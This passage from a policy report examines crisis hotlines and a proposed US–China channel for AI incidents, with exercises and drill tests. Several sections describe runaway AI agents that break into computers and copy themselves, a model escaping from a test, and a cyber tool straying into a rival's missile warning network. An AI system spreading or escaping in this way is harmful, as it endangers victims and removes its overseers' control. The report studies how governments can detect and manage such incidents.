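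Karson and Koh suggest that the foreign ministry lead for China, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and reviews models before release. The Cyberspace Administration might also lead. It has the technical staff and is close to the senior leadership, but it is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party. Karson and Koh recommend that it take part only as a state body.

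The people at these desks would understand a technical report, but few of them could stop a military operation. Xiao describes the same problem as a gap between expertise and authority. Companies and universities know the most about advanced AI, while governments decide what to do in a crisis. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building something more permanent later. That would be quick to arrange, but a named official won't always be available, so each contact needs a deputy and a duty telephone from the first day.

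The agreed texts do not settle any of this. The Treasury led the American side of the talks, but that does not establish whom Beijing should call in an emergency.

### How fast a warning must travel

An AI agent can act many times a second, so no message between people will prevent the first damage. A warning can still limit later damage and arrive before the victim retaliates. Its value depends heavily on whether the agent is spreading.

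A runaway agent that breaks into one new computer every ten minutes would enter 6 in an hour and 144 in a day. If it could copy itself and the number of copies doubled every two hours, one copy would become 4,096 in a day and nearly 17 million in two days. A call on the DTL requires two days' notice. These rates are invented, but they show why an alert should state early on whether the system can copy itself.

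The channel itself would probably cause little of the delay. If a company needs six hours to notice a break-in, its lawyers need three to approve a report and the government needs two to write an alert, the message leaves after eleven hours, and a faster circuit would save only seconds. A better solution is to let the duty desk send an incomplete alert within an hour of hearing from the company. That alert could leave the cause for later and cover only what the system is doing, which internet addresses it is using, whether anyone has stopped it, and when the next message will come.

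A military incident leaves less time to respond. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. A civilian desk that first had to contact a general would be too slow.

### What companies would have to report

Private companies own most of the systems likely to cause an incident and keep the records of what those systems did. A government that learns of a break-in from the newspapers cannot warn anybody in time. Karson and Koh acknowledge that both countries have poor domestic arrangements for reporting AI incidents, but think waiting for better ones would take too long.

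Before the September talks, the United States suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress considers this insufficient after the summer's break-ins. Companies also have reason to withhold information, because anything they tell the channel could be used in a lawsuit. American state attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

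A workable duty would be narrow, requiring a developer to tell its government within an hour of discovering that a model had entered an outside system without permission or that somebody had stolen a model. In return, the law could limit the use of that first report as evidence against the company, but not the company's liability for the damage. A late report would do more harm than a protected one, though critics could fairly object that this arrangement protects careless developers.

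In its post, the Chinese broadcaster demanded that any rules apply to American companies as much as to Chinese ones. A reporting duty written into both countries' laws would partly meet that demand. It would not cover every model, because many Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Once a criminal group runs a copy on its own computers, the developer cannot see what the model does, so the first warning would have to come from a victim.

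### After an alert

Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary and limited to technical facts, with no arguments about blame and no exchange of intelligence. That keeps it simple, but the recipient should at least acknowledge the alert, pass the addresses to those who can block them, and tell the sender what damage it finds. The sender should report when the system has stopped.

The two governments need to agree on three matters beforehand. The recipient may want to warn its companies, but the sender may fear that a public warning will help other attackers. The sender may have to describe the weakness that its model exploited, and the recipient's hackers could use that weakness elsewhere before anyone repairs it. The recipient may also demand that the sender shut down the model everywhere, which could cost an American company billions of dollars. The governments might agree that an alert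 allows the recipient to ask the sender to shut down the system causing the trouble, but not every copy of the model.

Such notices could easily become part of the rivalry, as a recent dispute shows. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. An American official might see such a warning as a trade measure, even if the flaw were real.

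### What a separate line would add

Technical staff could prevent some misunderstandings that a leader or a general would not. An operator on an ordinary military line may not know the difference between a stolen model and one that has escaped from a test, and may translate both as "an AI attack". Specialists who had agreed on terms and a standard form could ask better questions.

Most AI accidents would also be less sensitive than a military clash, because neither government would have to admit to moving troops and both could be victims of the same criminals. Karson and Koh think this shared interest is the best protection against China demanding concessions for taking part. They see signs of it in Xi's warnings about technology getting out of control, and in the Trump administration's tighter oversight of advanced models after Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group. The Center for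 American Progress argues that Chinese leaders probably fear an accident at an American company more than one at a Chinese company, which would give Beijing a reason to want the warnings.

Regular small exchanges could give officials practice before they need it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The record of the nuclear risk reduction centres supports this, but treaties obliged them to send most of their notices. A voluntary AI channel would have no such obligation, so the two governments should at least agree on a weekly test and a monthly exchange of closed cases.

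### What a separate line could make worse

A separate line for AI incidents would make it harder to know which line to use. If an AI-guided intrusion disabled the ground station of a Chinese military satellite, the existing space, cyber and military lines would all fit, and two desks might send different accounts of the same event. To prevent this, a rule could require the desk that first learns of an incident to send the alert under a single number, and require alerts about any nuclear or military system to go to the military line and the leaders' offices at the same time.

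An honest alert can give away secrets, such as what a model can do, which target it was assigned to practise on, or how investigators traced it. If the system belonged to an intelligence agency, the government would probably say nothing. The channel will therefore work better for companies' accidents than for those of armed forces and spies, which are more likely to lead to war.

A government could also attack deliberately and blame its AI. The summer's break-ins have made this excuse more believable by showing that such accidents happen. The recipient should look for help that a deliberate attacker would not want to give, such as the addresses the agent is using and a way to switch off its software. Even this help would not prove that the attack was an accident, since an attacker that had already copied what it wanted would lose little by providing it.

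The political objection to hotlines also applies to an AI channel, because AI does not make a government more willing to answer. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Placing the desk in a civilian ministry may protect it from some disputes, but those over chips, sanctions and copied models concern AI directly and could make an AI channel one of the first to be suspended.

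These objections apply more strongly to Jiang's military hotline than to a civilian desk. The two militaries have already agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and adding AI accidents to it would be easier than building and staffing another telephone line. The main advantages of a separate channel are technical staff and the frequent practice they would get from handling companies' accidents. If an AI accident affects nuclear forces, someone who can order those forces to hold back should be on the existing hotline.

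## Testing a hotline design against crisis scenarios

Designers test hotlines through exercises, in which people act out an invented crisis, and through drills with the real equipment, because nuclear crises are too rare and too dangerous to use as tests.

### The workshop behind CATALINK

The most detailed published exercise helped to produce CATALINK. On 21 and 22 October 2019 specialists from industry, government and universities met at Stanford. The Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security published the results the next May as *Last Chance*. The participants split into groups and worked through four scenarios:

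- **Taiwan.** A clash sinks an American frigate and two Chinese submarines, and automated response systems seem to have helped start it. An American military satellite link then fails for no clear reason. Both leaders want to negotiate, but each fears that calling first will look weak.
- **North Korea.** The army goes to its highest alert without warning. The government closes its diplomatic channels and ignores the inter-Korean hotline.
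- **Kaliningrad.** A NATO aircraft accidentally fires missiles at Russian batteries. An American warning system that uses AI then reports a rising chance of a counterattack, possibly because Russian hackers had corrupted its training data.
- **Dirty bombs.** A terrorist group may have hidden radioactive bombs in several capitals, and the CIA has 48 hours to open negotiations with it.

The groups concluded that leaders could manage with text, and perhaps a picture such as a radar track to show that an attack was an accident. They rejected video because it needs a lot of data and people can misread body language across cultures. They thought an encrypted app such as Signal would often be enough where mobile networks still worked. In every scenario they wanted a way to confirm who was writing. They also recognized that leaders would need to use an emergency system fairly often to feel comfortable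 with it. One presentation on software verification stressed that the system must deliver its messages reliably, even if it might send only one packet every five years.

In most of these scenarios, the main obstacle is something other than a broken link. The leaders in the Taiwan crisis hesitate out of pride, and North Korea doesn't answer. CATALINK could not reach the terrorists, because its users have to exchange keys in person beforehand. In the Kaliningrad case, the people running the warning systems lack an agreed way to check an alarm with the other side. The participants decided that technology matters less than the norms that determine whether two people can connect. They still chose to develop a text link between leaders, perhaps partly because the workshop started from Grosse's proposal for one.

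*Last Chance* also includes a chart by Paul Davis of RAND, an American research organisation, that lists seven combinations of damage, demand and trust. It marks four as needing something like CATALINK, and in all four, attacks or faults have badly degraded the networks. A buyer should therefore test a new system under that kind of damage, since it may add little when everything else works.

### What later exercises added

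*Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) describes a May 2023 workshop in London that included participants from China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Two groups each discussed a crisis over Taiwan and another involving China, India and Pakistan. Participants were reluctant to use force but broadly agreed on moving military forces into the region to show resolve. An adversary could easily mistake such movements for preparations to attack, so a hotline needs to let governments explain them.

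Several participants said that hotlines work best while a government is still undecided about going to war. A state that has chosen war is unlikely to say so on one. Participants disagreed about whether CATALINK should connect only leaders or military commanders too, and whether to use it early or as a last resort. Some wanted governments to improve existing lines first, such as the one between the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries.

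They also suggested testing CATALINK with different sets of features in games. The most useful version would give many teams the same crisis, provide a hotline to a randomly chosen half, and compare how often each half escalated. None of the hotline workshops described here did this, so they show what experts worry about but not how much a hotline helps.

In the Geneva exercise of February 2026, technical failures piled up over several turns. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the crisis moved much faster than the players could check their information. They could authenticate messages through diplomats or other intermediaries, but that risked long delays.

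Other games have studied AI without testing a hotline. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI and saw no effect on strategy. Leaders may therefore make no allowance for a rival that has lost control of its software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024) describes a tabletop exercise in which players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. An urgent notice may therefore carry more weight if a named officer vouches for it.

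*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, another wargame study, links the ability to hack an enemy's nuclear command system to a risk of inadvertent nuclear use, and weaknesses in a state's own system to a risk of accidental use. It points to both misplaced confidence and fear as dangers. A hotline test should therefore include the government whose software caused the crisis, because its officials may be too sure that nothing has gone wrong.

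### Five measurements

These findings suggest five tests that two governments could run in peacetime. The pass marks are proposals.

1. **Minutes from decision to delivery.** Start the clock when the leader approves a message and stop it when the other leader has read it in translation. An urgent notice should take no more than eight minutes in nine trials out of ten. In Blair's timeline, a notice approved two minutes after launch would then arrive just as the president began to deliberate.
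2. **Odds of a successful forgery.** Calculate the odds of guessing a valid authentication code, then hire a team to get a false message in front of an official by any means, including bribery and stolen keys.
3. **Service after two routes are lost.** Disconnect every possible pair of routes in turn, without telling the operators which, and send 500 characters each time. Three routes have three pairs and five routes have ten. Every message should arrive.
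4. **Share of unannounced drills answered.** Call at night, at weekends and on holidays. An operator should acknowledge the call within two minutes, and someone with authority should reply within fifteen.
5. **Ability to reach a deputy.** Declare the leader and the first deputy unavailable. The next person in line should be able to open the terminal and send a valid message within the same fifteen minutes.

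A few successful tests prove little about a hotline's reliability. If a government answers all of 20 unannounced drills, its true answer rate could still be as low as 86%, using the usual 95% confidence level. A year of weekly drills without a miss raises that lower bound to 94%. Showing a rate of at least 99% would take 299 drills without a miss, or almost six years of weekly drills. Similarly, if a hired team tries to forge a message 20 times and fails each time, its true chance of success could still be as high as 14%. These calculations assume that the trials are much alike, but a real attacker would look for a day when the hotline was most vulnerable.

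### One crisis, minute by minute

In this invented crisis, no missile is in flight, but an American cyber defence tool pursues a hacker into a rival's missile warning network. By coincidence, someone releases a fake video of the US president at almost the same time.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tool disables a computer in the rival's network, and one radar stops reporting |
| 3 | In the fake video, the president announces that missiles are on their way |
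| 5 | The rival's duty officers report the missing radar; their satellites show no launch |
| 7 | The rival's leader hears about the radar and the video together |
| 9 | American operators notice where the tool has gone |
| 11 | They stop it and alert the duty officer |
| 12 | The president approves a message to the rival |
| 20 | The rival's last chance to order a launch before the supposed missiles arrive |
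| 33 | The supposed missiles would arrive |

The deadline at minute 20 assumes that the rival plans to launch before impact and needs as much time as the United States does in Blair's account. The satellites give the rival's leader one good piece of evidence that there is no attack. But the video seems to explain the dead radar, which makes the video more believable. Like the players in Geneva, the leader can't tell deception from technical failure.

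The president's message says that an American program entered the network by mistake, operators have stopped it, the video is fake, and the United States has launched nothing. The message must arrive within eight minutes. The rival is Russia for the Washington–Moscow link and China for the DTL and the AI incident channel. For CATALINK, it could be either if both had joined.

**Washington–Moscow link.** At the fastest pace of translation and delivery recorded in 1967, the message arrives at minute 21, one minute late. Moscow could also write first. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents requires each side to notify the other of signs of interference with its warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. If Moscow approved a question at minute 7, it would reach Washington at about minute 16, leaving too little time for an answer.

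**DTL.** The 48 hours' notice makes this line useless here. In practice Washington would try the separate line between the two leaders.

**CATALINK.** If the other terminal is ready, the message arrives at minute 22, based on the ten-minute estimate in *Last Chance*, which assumes a slow radio link. In this crisis the ordinary networks still work, so CATALINK's main advantage does not matter.

**AI incident channel.** The channel is meant for crises much like this one, but its staffing and procedures haven't been announced, so nobody outside the two governments can say how well it would work. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack (cited in EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

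The table applies the five tests to each design. "Not public" means that public sources do not give the answer.

| Test | Washington–Moscow link | DTL | CATALINK as proposed | AI incident channel as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of the message approved at minute 12 | About minute 21 | At least 48 hours later, at the defence ministry | About minute 22, by its designers' estimate | Not public |
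| Odds of a successful forgery | Not public | Not public | Tiny in theory; no published trial | Not public |
| Service after two routes are lost | Yes, on paper | Not public | Yes, on paper | Not public |
| Unannounced drills answered | Not public | Not public | None possible yet | Not public |
| Ability to reach a deputy | Not public | Not public | Proposed | Not public |

The designs in the first row differ by only a minute or two, which is well within the error of these estimates, so the row does not show that one is faster than another. Many of the other gaps in the table are deliberate, because publishing a weakness would help an attacker. A government can still fill in much of the table for its own end of a line, and a legislature can ask for the results in a closed session before funding a replacement.

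### Changing one assumption at a time

If the two governments had agreed on a translated text in advance, and delivery to the leader took two minutes, the president's message would arrive over the Washington–Moscow link at minute 14. Letting a duty officer send it at minute 11 would save another minute, and neither change would need new equipment.

The Americans could do better still by sending the denial first and explaining the tool later. They can see the video as soon as it appears, and do not need to know about the tool to deny a launch. If an officer confirmed the facts and sent "We have launched no missiles; the video is fake" at minute 6, it could arrive at minute 8. The denial would have to include only what the officer had checked, because an added claim that no American program was involved would soon turn out to be false and could discredit later messages.

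Detecting the tool quickly matters more than any of this. The scenario optimistically assumes that the operators notice it within nine minutes. If they needed an hour, no hotline could carry an explanation of the dead radar before the deadline, though the early denial would still get through.

The ranking changes if something also cuts the cable and both satellite circuits between Washington and Moscow. The existing link then delivers nothing, while a finished CATALINK might still deliver its message at minute 22. That would be too late for this deadline but in time for a leader who had decided to wait. The case for CATALINK depends on how likely such damage is.

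### What a drill can show, and what only a war can

A drill can uncover most ordinary faults. The night operator may not have the right keys, a deputy may have no way to open the terminal, or two "separate" satellite circuits may share a power supply. Two desks that receive reports of the same intrusion may each assume the other will send the alert. Organisers can find this last fault only by rehearsing the radar failure and the video together, because each desk may handle its own part correctly.

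Engineers can test individual parts of a hotline against some wartime dangers. They can expose a terminal to an artificial electromagnetic pulse or jam a receiver on a test range. But they cannot set off a nuclear explosion in space to see how cable stations, satellites and power grids would fail together. A presentation at the Stanford workshop distinguished attacks meant to disrupt communications from those that disrupt them as a side effect. Engineers can imitate deliberate disruption more easily on a test range because they know the attacker's aim.

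Only a real war would show whether the enemy spares the terminals, or whether a leader in hiding dares to transmit. Drills show even less about whether the other side is willing to answer. China could answer every test call on the DTL for years and still ignore it in the next crisis, as it did after the balloon incident, because answering a drill carries no political risk. The *Last Chance* participants accepted that simulations can't reproduce all the pressures of a real crisis. A minor real incident, such as a collision at sea or a stray drone, is a better test of willingness, so governments should record how long the other side took to answer each time and who finally answered.
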